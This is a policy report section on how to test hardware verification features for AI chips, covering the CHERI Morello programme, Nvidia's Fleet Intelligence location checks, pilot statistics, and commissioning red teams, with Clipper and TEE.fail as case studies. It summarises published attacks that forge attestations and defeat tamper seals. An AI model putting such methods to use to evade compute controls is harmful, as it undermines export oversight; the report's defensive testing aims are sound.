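A test chip made with an older, cheaper manufacturing process can make a design look easier to tamper with than it is. Petrie argues that the features of modern AI chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit. Older processes produce larger features, so the red team might succeed at an edit on the test chip that would fail on the production chip. Testing the production chip would settle the question, but any repair to the circuit would then have to wait for another tape-out.

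### The Morello precedent

Britain has already built an expensive prototype processor and given it to outsiders before commercial adoption. Its Digital Security by Design programme, which ran from 2019 to 2025, promoted CHERI, a technology that makes a processor block software from using memory outside its permitted bounds. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* describes how the chip designer Arm created the Morello chip and board by adding CHERI to a processor design that major cloud providers already used. Arm had worked with Cambridge researchers for years before it announced the project in September 2019, and it planned the board for early 2022, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *SRI and Cambridge release CHERI software stack for Arm Morello*. UKRI, the British research funder that managed the programme, wanted a high-performance prototype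 so that researchers could test CHERI with real software (UKRI 2025).

The government put in £70 million and later added £13.5 million. UKRI recognises £270 million of industry co-investment, but its *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) counts just over £238 million. Both figures are more than twice the £117 million target.

Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, ran an access scheme for 51 companies in six groups, according to CHERI Alliance's *Digital Catapult*. Participants in one round received a board, guides and technical support for six months, and reported their findings back, according to Digital Catapult's *Ten companies will test next generation cybersecurity technologies*. Universities and research laboratories also had boards.

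The evaluators concluded that CHERI was technically sound and could mitigate about 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities. Funded projects had produced 209 publications and more than 31 pieces of software. But as of July 2025, no live product was based on the technology, and the programme had missed its target of 200 companies evaluating the board positively. The evaluators relied largely on programme documents and interviews with participants and experts, so the negative findings are more persuasive than the praise.

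The original plan was for Arm to adopt CHERI in a standard design, which would then spread through phones. The evaluators now think this unlikely in the medium term, because updating all the software would cost too much without demand from a major supplier. Smaller boards based on RISC-V, an open processor standard, did more for adoption. They led to the first announcements of commercial CHERI products, and the programme's final group of companies used them instead of Morello.

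This suggests two lessons for a sponsor of AI chip prototypes. The cost of adoption can remain the main obstacle even after a prototype proves that a feature works, so the tests should include data-centre operators as well as security researchers. A simple board may also attract manufacturers sooner than an impressive one. The comparison is limited because CHERI protects the board's user and most participants had good reason to want it to work, whereas a verification testbed has to recruit people who will act as hostile owners.

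### What outsiders need from a testbed

First, outside testers need enough sample units to destroy some of them. Morello boards came from a limited production run, and demand was high enough that the University of Cambridge collected used boards and passed them on, according to its *Arm Morello return programme*. Reuse works for software experiments but not for tests that cut the chip open. At the April 2026 US price of about $69,000 per B300, ten chips for destructive tests would cost roughly $690,000.

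Good documentation saves testers time working out how the chip behaves. Arm publishes a technical manual, development tools and a software model of the whole Morello platform, so researchers can begin without a board. Tee and Happel had no such help with the H200 and improved their fingerprint by trial and error. They think inside knowledge of GPUs would greatly help anyone trying to break the fingerprint.

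Debug access lets testers see what happens inside the chip when an attack fails. A glitch may have missed the signature check entirely, or it may have been a few billionths of a second late. Only the second result suggests that another week's work would succeed. Testers should repeat any successful attack on a locked unit, because a smuggler will not have debug access.

The testbed should also include a reference attack with fixed equipment, instructions and time limits that any laboratory can repeat. For a location check, this might be a relay server connected to an overclocked GPU 1,000 km away. Developers would run the attack against every new version to check whether a repair had worked and whether an update had reintroduced an old vulnerability. It should supplement newly devised attacks, since developers will soon learn to defeat it.

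Finally, testers need permission to publish their results, including when they fail to break the feature. A contract could give the chipmaker time, such as 90 days, to repair a flaw before testers publish the details. If the firm can block publication altogether, legislators may see only the tests that the feature passed.

### Why chip firms resist, and what they could offer

Giving outsiders documentation and debug access could expose trade secrets, because security features are often so closely tied to the rest of a proprietary chip that a firm cannot easily reveal one without the other. Chip firms also compromise on security testing in the rush to release new products, and buyers are poorly equipped to notice, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

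The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia has been developing optional fleet-monitoring software, and that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned it about possible back doors in its products. Nvidia denies having any, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," which CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes while arguing for the bill. Nvidia therefore has a further reason for caution, because a public testbed for tracking or licensing features could make its denials less convincing abroad, even if the features never reached a product.

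Secrecy also has some defensive value. A smuggler with the circuit diagrams can prepare an attack faster, and Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure enclosures commonly rely on hiding how the enclosures work. But one leak can remove that advantage from every unit at once. A product that owes part of its ENISA score to secret design details could lose its rating if an insider leaks them. Sponsors should ask for a second score that assumes the attacker already has the design documents.

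One compromise is to open only the verification parts. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security processors, and a flexHEG interlock could work without revealing the AI chip's internal design. The Morello partners took a similar approach to intellectual property, disclosing the concepts needed to implement CHERI so that patents would not prevent others from using it.

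For parts that must stay confidential, a firm could let a few independent testers examine them under non-disclosure agreements and publish the cost and success rate of each attack without the circuit details. It could also supply development chips that accept firmware signed with a separate test key, so researchers could change the code freely without gaining control over chips already sold.

These arrangements may satisfy a domestic regulator but not a rival state that distrusts both the testers and the manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that suspicious governments could review every design choice together, or each supply a guarantee processor and have the device lock if the two processors disagree. In their example, duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, and Aarne and Petrie doubt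 that existing commercial enclosures would be good enough.

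## Running a voluntary deployment

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing so far to a field trial of a location check. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In less than a year, the company went from offering it as an optional management tool to requiring it for some customers. Nvidia has not published any measurement of how well the software locates chips.

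### From optional software to a requirement

Reuters (2025) was the first to report, on 10 December, that Nvidia had built location verification technology. According to a reprint of the report, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, Nvidia had demonstrated the technology privately and planned to offer it as an optional update. That month Nvidia described an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and it was recruiting early users for the service under another name, Nvidia GPU Health.

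Nvidia announced the general release of Fleet Intelligence in a technical post, which TecnoAndroid (2026) dates to 11 May 2026. The service was free to anyone who owned, operated or rented data-centre GPUs. Nvidia credited feedback from two early users, the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

The first reported requirement to enrol came in November. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol before becoming official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report of 6 November relayed by Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would have to join.

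On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm. Nvidia would also continue its physical checks at customer sites. But according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models covered and did not say what would happen to firms that refuse.

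### What the software measures

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads temperatures, power use, errors and network activity, and streams this telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the server's settings, and its code is public. A dashboard shows operators their machines, grouped into "compute zones" by physical or cloud location. If the operator supplies that location at enrolment, the zone shows only where the operator says the machines are. An owner who controls the server could also alter unsigned telemetry before it reaches Nvidia.

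Attestation is harder to fake. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs these measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or fail.

Attestation would help against at least one alleged smuggling method. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers, partly by showing inspectors dummy servers. A dummy server cannot produce the signature that attestation requires. But attestation alone does not prove where a chip is, because a GPU in Shanghai can send a genuine signature over the internet as easily as one in Malaysia. Nvidia also supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin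 chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

Network delay is the only one of these signals that gives independent evidence of a GPU's location. The software that Reuters described would time a GPU's communication with servers run by Nvidia. The May 2026 technical post covers telemetry and attestation in some detail but does not describe any delay measurement, and TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified how audits will verify location. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 100,000 GPUs undergo a timed check or whether the dashboard's locations come mostly from customers.

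### How accurate is the location?

An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software's location estimate was on a par with those of other internet-based services. Exame describes it as good enough to estimate the country. The most specific figure available is an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Voltgrid News attributes this figure to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, citing Tech Times. It applies to ping-based checks in general and does not come from a test of Nvidia's software.

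Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so an extra 32 km each way adds 0.32 milliseconds to a round trip. To locate a chip to within 32 km, the verifier would need a nearby server, a direct cable route, and a measure of the chip's signing time accurate to a third of a millisecond. Even then, it could not reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

Catching most smugglers requires much less precision. If a chip were moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, roughly 3,700 km away, its replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least about 25 milliseconds longer, even in a straight line at the speed of light. Congestion can add as much delay to a chip that hasn't moved, but it never makes replies faster, so the verifier can send many pings and keep the quickest. If congestion slowed 90% of pings at random, all 50 pings in a batch would be slow only about 0.5%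 of the time. Real congestion can last for hours, so the verifier should spread the pings over a day or more. An indirect cable route is a worse problem because it delays every ping, which makes a chip that hasn't moved look far away every time.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Fleet Intelligence's accuracy, false-alarm rate or ability to detect when a chip has been moved. According to Voltgrid News, no outside party has checked even the number of GPUs it covers. Without a total for Nvidia's installed base, that number can't be converted into a share, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's statement that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China alone gives a rough sense of scale (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

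### A protocol that would produce evidence

Fleet Intelligence could supply the software for a proper pilot, but someone other than Nvidia should choose the sites and keep the records. Volunteers will tend to offer their best-connected buildings, so the sponsor should ask each operator for a full list of sites and choose at random within categories such as chip generation and distance from the nearest verification server. The sample should include Hopper chips and at least one site that keeps its machines off the internet. It should also include American sites for comparison. If indirect cable routes made false alarms ten times as common in Malaysia as in Texas, a pilot confined to Southeast Asia could not reveal the difference, and regulators might mistake network delays for smuggling.

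Before anyone switches on the verification feature, an independent team should record every chip's serial number, firmware and position. Each chip should sign a fresh challenge while the team is in the room and the outside network is disconnected, so that a real chip elsewhere cannot sign on behalf of a fake one in the room. The team should also list spares in storage, which would otherwise look like missing chips later.

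An outside inventory would help settle disputes like the one over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had counted every Nvidia GPU there. Warren rejected this at the hearing, citing reports that some of those chips had turned up in Shanghai. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

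To measure how often the verifier misses a move, the sponsor should secretly move some chips to places that the pilot treats as forbidden. Neither the data-centre operators nor the people running the verifier should know which chips will move or when, because they might watch those chips more closely. Technicians would notice a server disappearing from their own racks, so the sponsor could buy a few dozen servers, place them in participating data centres as an ordinary tenant, and move them under a confidential agreement with one senior manager at each site. The destinations should be countries where the chips are legal, at about the same network distance as the places that worry regulators. The sponsor should also take some servers out and put them straight back, to check whether the verifier mistakes maintenance for a move.

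The sponsor should log a cause for every alarm and separate late replies from missing ones. A late reply may come from a congested network, while a missing one may mean a dead chip, a power cut or a failure of the verification server. The sponsor also needs to record how long the verifier takes to detect each planted move. Exame reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege about $510 million worth of equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. An alarm that took 30 days could have come after all of that equipment had shipped.

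Nvidia describes its agent as having a low footprint but gives no figure for the slowdown. To measure it, operators could run the same AI training job repeatedly, with the agent switched on or off at random. If running times normally vary by about 1%, operators would need about 400 runs with the agent and 400 without for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2% slowdown. The sponsor should also count the hours staff spend installing the software and answering false alarms.

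A pilot needs rules on data access from the start because full telemetry can show a competitor how busy a data centre is. A location check needs only the chip's identity, the time, the delay and the attestation result, so the operator could keep everything else private. Auditors should get the location records directly from the service, not from the operator, who could edit a downloaded report. Accounts of Nvidia's own access differ. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data, while Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that Nvidia can see if its chips appear in regions where they are not permitted. A written pilot agreement should specify what location data Nvidia can see.

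When the pilot ends, the sponsor should publish the number of chips, moves, misses, alarms and outages for each type of site, with company names removed if necessary. The results should include data from sites that withdrew, up to the day they left, because otherwise they would omit the false alarms of an operator that quit after a bad month.

### What the numbers would show

Suppose the sponsor plants 300 relocations and the verifier catches them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. The sponsor can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. One miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

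This calculation treats the 300 moves as independent, but eight GPUs in the same server share a network connection and will probably all pass or fail together. If the 300 chips moved in 30 batches of ten, and the verifier caught or missed each batch as a whole, the sponsor would have only 30 independent observations and the bound would be about 9.5%. Moving 30 servers ten times each, in different months and between different sites, would come closer to 300 independent tests.

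False alarms matter more as the system grows. Suppose a national scheme covers a million chips, smugglers divert 100 of them in a month, and the verifier catches 90. If 0.1% of the chips raise a false alarm that month, investigators will receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the 90 real ones, so only about 8% of the alarms will be real. The table shows how that share changes with the false-alarm rate.

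| Chips raising a false alarm each month | False alarms per million chips | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A limit of one false alarm a year per thousand chips would allow about 83 false alarms a month per million chips, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be real. A less accurate system could get a similar result by adding a second check. If pings from another server the next day cleared 95% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept all 90 real ones, 64% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a second check would not clear a chip whose connection is always indirect. Investigators could also group alarms by site, since one cut cable might disconnect thousands of chips and a single phone call could explain all of those alarms.

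Rates this low are hard to measure in a small pilot. With 10,000 chips over six months, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a month would produce about 60 alarms, enough for a useful estimate. A rate of 0.01% would produce about six, and six alarms would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.004% to 0.022% a month. For a million chips, that range is about 37 to 218 false alarms a month. If Fleet Intelligence does perform a timed check, one month of logs from Nvidia's 100,000 GPUs would contain more data than this entire pilot.

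### Most volunteers have nothing to hide

The servers in those 300 planted relocations would run genuine, unmodified software and make no attempt to evade the verifier. A smuggler would try to evade it, so the verifier could miss fewer than 1% of relocations in the pilot and still miss nearly all of those by someone who has learned to fake the replies. Adding volunteers would only make the estimate of the pilot's miss rate more precise. Measuring the miss rate against evasion requires deliberate attacks by experts.

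Smugglers may not join a voluntary deployment. Jacobs thought the original opt-in software was unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. Physical inspections can be blocked too. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were blocked, but that it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

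The November requirement will bring in some operators who would have declined, but it applies to neoclouds, and smuggled chips often take other routes. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit, identified purchases through research initiatives and shell companies. Huang told the Senate that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". A pilot that enrols only Nvidia's direct customers could therefore work as designed and still miss diversion further down the supply chain. The sponsor should at least trace a sample of chips through resellers and report how many it cannot find.

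Refusals are worth recording too. If 40 of 100 invited operators decline, the results describe only the 60 that accept. Some of the 40 will have innocent reasons, such as a customer contract that forbids outside monitoring, so a refusal alone is poor evidence of smuggling. But if refusals come mostly from recent buyers with no public address, inspectors can check those buyers first.

### Back doors, privacy and sovereignty

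In August 2025, Nvidia argued against building controls into chips, saying that a kill switch would give hackers a way in and be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. It also argued that phone-tracking apps were not a precedent because they are optional software that the user controls.

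A location check does not need a kill switch, and the bill before Congress at the time would not have required one. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and customers can inspect the agent's code for hidden functions. That answers much of the back-door objection, although publishing the agent does not let customers inspect Nvidia's cloud service or the firmware that signs the measurements. The November requirement also weakens Nvidia's distinction, because the software will no longer be optional for the neoclouds it covers. In the same statement, Nvidia called for "rigorous internal testing, independent validation and full compliance with global cybersecurity standards", and an outside pilot would supply the independent validation.

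Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that operators can route pings through proxies, that location records could expose sensitive sites to attackers, and that false positives would burden honest firms while smugglers carried on. The proxy argument is weak against a timed, signed check because a detour normally adds delay, which makes the chip look further away. The argument is much stronger if the owner can copy the chip's key or speed up its reply.

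The worry about sensitive sites is reasonable, because a database of every large GPU cluster would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. A regulator that only needs to know whether a chip has left its permitted region doesn't need exact coordinates, so the verifier could release a yes or no for each chip and delete the raw delay measurements after a fixed period. A pilot could test whether investigators can still resolve alarms under those rules.

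Hoefer also points out that a GPU in Singapore may be used by an intermediary with ties to China. No location check can detect that, however accurate it is. Commerce's November rules on remote access address this problem separately.

Foreign governments have reasons to distrust a check that an American company runs for an American regulator. China was already questioning Nvidia about back doors in 2025, and making the software compulsory elsewhere is unlikely to reassure it. TecnoAndroid notes that European providers face questions about sending telemetry abroad and keeping records for US audits. As a compromise, the host country could run the verification servers and send BIS only the results. BIS would then have to trust the host government, so both might prefer servers that each can inspect.

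Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose who buys its GPUs to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Giving his ministry the pilot's results for Malaysian sites would be an easy way to win its cooperation.

Honest customers may object more to unequal treatment than to the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. He worries that the new US rules are "vilifying an entire region" and adding another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed screening. Including American and European sites in the pilot would partly answer that complaint and provide a comparison group.

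### When does a condition of sale stop being voluntary?

An operator has a real choice if it can refuse the software and still buy comparable chips on similar terms. The December 2025 version easily met that test. The condition for partner status was a borderline case because firms that refused could still buy chips but gave up preferred access, which can be a serious loss when chips are scarce. Nvidia reportedly now demands neoclouds' customer lists before allocating GPUs, and because demand exceeds supply, allocation determines which neoclouds grow (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

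The requirement of 30 November fails the test for any neocloud that depends on new Nvidia chips. Operators in Southeast Asia have even less room to bargain. Commerce now requires export licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Nvidia has stopped shipments to the first four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Rudometkin is consenting mainly to get the chips. He told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps to win approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

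A private requirement still differs from a legal mandate because Nvidia can change it, or waive it for a favoured customer, without a vote in Congress. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. An operator wrongly flagged as a smuggler may have no formal way to appeal. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in showing Congress that its system works, which is another reason for someone else to measure it.

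A mandatory deployment includes reluctant operators, and perhaps a few dishonest ones, so its sample is less skewed toward cooperative firms. But firms that fear losing their chip supply may hide outages or avoid complaining about false alarms, which a pilot needs to record. A sponsor could reduce that pressure by promising that nothing reported during the pilot will affect a firm's chip allocation or export licence, except evidence of diversion. Nvidia has not set a start date for its requirement, so it could still run a pilot on those terms first.

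## Commissioning an independent attack on the feature

To learn how well a verification feature resists owners who want to fool it, a sponsor has to hire people to attack it as those owners would. The sponsor sets the scope, chooses a team, decides how much of the design to disclose, supplies sample units, and fixes the time and budget. The team attacks the feature and reports what it finds, the manufacturer repairs what it can, and testers attack again. Setting the wrong scope can make all the later work worthless, as happened with the Clipper chip.

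### Scope and the Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, a chip that encrypted phone calls with a strong cipher called Skipjack. At the start of every call, the chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The LEAF contained a copy of the call's key, encrypted with another key that the government held, so investigators with legal authority could listen in. The LEAF had to work even if the user wanted to disable it, just as a location check on an AI chip has to work even if the chip's owner wants to evade it.

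The government kept its Skipjack cipher secret, so critics could not check it. To reassure them, it invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher and publish their opinion. Five accepted, first met on 21 June 1993 and published five weeks later. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut. They also considered an attacker who tried every key, comparing Skipjack's 80-bit keys with the 56-bit keys of DES, the existing standard. Each of the 24 extra bits doubles the work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

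The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they mostly reviewed the design and testing process of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had created the cipher, and added several tests of their own. They also recognised that security depended on the whole system, including the LEAF. Parts of that system were still being designed, and the reviewers deferred their assessment of it to a final report.

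The flaw was in the part they had deferred. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) describes finding it while working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. He looked for what stopped a user from sending a false LEAF and found that the receiving chip relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore keep trying until the chip accepted a LEAF that was useless to investigators, and still have Skipjack's full protection.

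Blaze's draft of May 1994 gave the search time as 28 minutes. NIST, the US standards agency, replied in June with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the flaw exposed nobody's messages and that 28 minutes was too long to wait for a phone call to connect. It added that government researchers had known and accepted that a user willing to spend substantial time and trouble could nullify the LEAF. These points were reasonable, but the last would have been more convincing if it had been published in 1993 as a pass mark stated in minutes. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper, because it required costly hardware and a database of keys that thieves would want.

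The 1993 reviewers gave a sound answer to a question that mattered little to the police. A sponsor could repeat the mistake by asking a team to attack only the signature algorithm in a location check. The algorithm would almost certainly survive, but the sponsor still would not know whether a smuggler could bypass the check. The weak point may be how the factory loads the key, how the verifier treats a chip replaced under warranty, or who has the authority to dismiss an alarm.

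The scope should start from the claim being tested, for example that the verifier flags a chip within 30 days of a 500 km move, and count any method that makes the claim false as a successful attack. Roger Johnston, who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years defeating security seals, writes in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that the bad guys "get to define the problem". If the sponsor excludes something, such as sabotage in the supply chain, the published result should state the exclusion.

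### When the manufacturer excludes the owner

A scope can also fail if it copies the manufacturer's threat model. Many proposals for verifying AI chips reuse confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and signs a statement about what is running. Intel and AMD designed their server versions, TDX and SEV-SNP, to protect a customer's data from the cloud provider's software, and relied on the data centre for physical security. An export regulator cannot do the same, because the data centre's operator may be the smuggler.

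Academic researchers have shown how much that difference matters. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used physical access to capture data from servers with older DDR4 memory. A third, TEE.fail, disclosed that October, worked on newer DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that this exposed the latest Intel and AMD systems to attack.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The paper reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, using second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. An error that large is a good reason to build an attack before basing policy on its estimated cost.

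The researchers extracted attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could forge Intel's signed assurance that a program is running under TDX's protection, and the forgeries passed as genuine. They also extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

Neither company treated this as a fault to repair. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope and did not issue a vulnerability number, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. AMD's security bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing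 processors. The companies are entitled to limit what they promise to customers, but neither has promised protection against the chip's owner, which a regulator relying on their products needs.

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues did not have to extract a key from a GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's design, describes it as inheriting the threat assumptions of Intel's and AMD's systems. The team presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, which let them pass the check while running programs without any protection.

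It is unclear whether Nvidia has fixed this. The Intel processors still have the weakness, and verification still depends on them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks an Intel TDX statement together with the GPU's report. However, Nvidia may have linked the two statements more tightly, so that a verifier can detect when they come from different machines. A red team could check this early on, and the sponsor should explicitly request that check.

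The damage also depends on the feature. A check on what software a chip has been running can't be trusted if the owner can forge the processor's statement. The damage is smaller for a ping check signed by the GPU's own key, because a borrowed signature still has to travel from wherever the GPU is. Borrowed signatures could still help a smuggler pass off a dummy server as a real one if the GPU stays online during the inspection.

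Some blockchain services responded to TEE.fail by checking that their machines sit in trusted data centres, or by accepting only listed processors. That works for a service that can choose its hosts, but it is circular for export control, because regulators wanted attestation partly to find out where the machines are. New proposals still don't address this kind of attack. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of AI models with TDX and the H100, puts both tampering with memory connections and swapping GPUs out of scope. A company renting cloud servers might accept those exclusions, but if a test for an anti-smuggling law adopted them, it would leave out an attack costing less than $1,000.

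### Choosing the team

Sponsors can hire university researchers, a commercial hardware laboratory or a classified government team. They differ in more than skill.

| Team | Skill | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | Good at new attacks, with less reason to repeat them on many units | Usually free to choose targets, but may need a firm's samples | Normally publishes its methods |
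| Commercial laboratory | Good at repeatable work with established tools | Depends on clients for its next contract | Publishes if the contract allows |
| Classified government team | Best placed to imitate a state | May serve an agency that wants the feature | Can publish little beyond its conclusion |

TEE.fail shows the strengths of the academic approach. Researchers from two universities and a small company picked a target whose makers had ruled out the attack, and published schematics so that others could check the work. But a regulator also needs to know what the attack costs on the thousandth chip, and few academics would volunteer to measure that because universities reward discoveries more than careful repetition.

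A commercial laboratory will attack the feature if the contract pays for it. Commercial firms can also publish useful work, such as CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, which evaluates whether attestation extends consistently across Intel TDX and Nvidia H100s on Google's cloud. Tests on rented cloud machines are a good way to find software problems, but a tenant cannot open the server to attack the hardware. A sponsor should therefore ask a laboratory for evidence of physical attacks on large processors, rather than accept a general record in security.

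The Clipper documents give a rare account of a team doing classified work. Dozens of evaluators inside the NSA tried to break the Skipjack cipher, many of them for at least a year, and the agency added less experienced people who had not been influenced by past approaches. Few outside teams could match that effort. But the NSA had also designed the cipher, and until it published Skipjack in 1998, the public had to rely on the word of the agency and the five reviewers.

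A researcher's independence depends on their managers as well as their employer. Blaze worked for AT&T, the only company that ever sold a full product based on Clipper. Some AT&T executives could not understand why he would publish his attack on it, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. A contract can provide some of the same protection by guaranteeing publication and paying the team the same fee whether or not it breaks the feature.

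For a location check, it is probably best to have a commercial laboratory do the main work and a small academic group pursue whatever looks promising. If the feature is claimed to resist attacks by states, a classified team should be added. That team could tell the regulator privately how it broke the feature and publish only the number of chips per month it could defeat the feature on. The government department should choose all three teams, because a chipmaker that selects its own attackers can avoid those it thinks most likely to succeed.

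Physical attacks also require people a computer security firm might not think to hire. Johnston's team included an artist, a former car-body repairman and an industrial psychologist, alongside physicists and technicians. The psychologist was useful because defeating a seal mostly means fooling its inspector.

### Design knowledge and sample units

The main team should have the design documents from the first day, because smugglers could get them through a leak. When Brickell and colleagues analysed Skipjack, they likewise assumed that the attacker knew how it worked.

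A second, smaller team could work with only what a smuggler can buy or look up. If the informed team needs six weeks and the uninformed one needs six months, secrecy delays an attack by about four and a half months, but only until somebody leaks the documents. If both need six weeks, the firm loses little security by publishing more. Blaze found the LEAF flaw without access to classified details, so the second team's work also tests the feature itself.

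The samples should include ordinary retail units that the sponsor buys anonymously, because a manufacturer might send its best-made ones. Besides the chips that a testbed supplies, the team needs a server, an account with the verifier, and the instructions that technicians receive. Blaze could start straight away because the NSA's card had an open software interface. Otherwise he would have had to remove a Clipper chip from a telephone device, work out its connections and build an interface himself.

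### Time and money

If a sponsor hired six people for eight months, the work would total 48 person-months, 16 times the three that ENISA expects for a new card chip. The labour would cost about $960,000 at the roughly $240,000 per person-year that Petrie and Aarne's low estimates imply. Buying ten B300 chips at the April 2026 US price would bring the total to about $1.65 million, before any special equipment.

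Johnston divides an assessment into 12 steps. The team first learns how people really use the device. It talks to junior staff for this, because managers and designers often have an unrealistic picture. It then experiments, brainstorms without criticism, experiments again, ranks the ideas, partly develops the best and judges which are feasible. Next it devises countermeasures. It then perfects, demonstrates and rigorously tests the attacks before testing the countermeasures.

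Johnston found that sponsors rarely pay for the last four steps because they are slow, expensive and uncomfortable for managers. For a chip feature, those steps produce the numbers a legislator needs most, such as how many hours the attack takes per chip and what share of chips survive it. The sponsor could reserve a third of the budget for these steps so that the search for a first break doesn't use up all the money.

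### What the seal studies say about enclosures

Johnston also advises trying simple attacks first, even against advanced devices, and the Los Alamos results show why. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia describe an early study in which they defeated all 94 types of seal they examined, using 132 different attacks. Defeating a seal meant getting at whatever it protected without leaving evidence that the normal inspection would detect. A practised person working alone needed 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to just over two hours. The attacks cost $56 on average and $750 at most.

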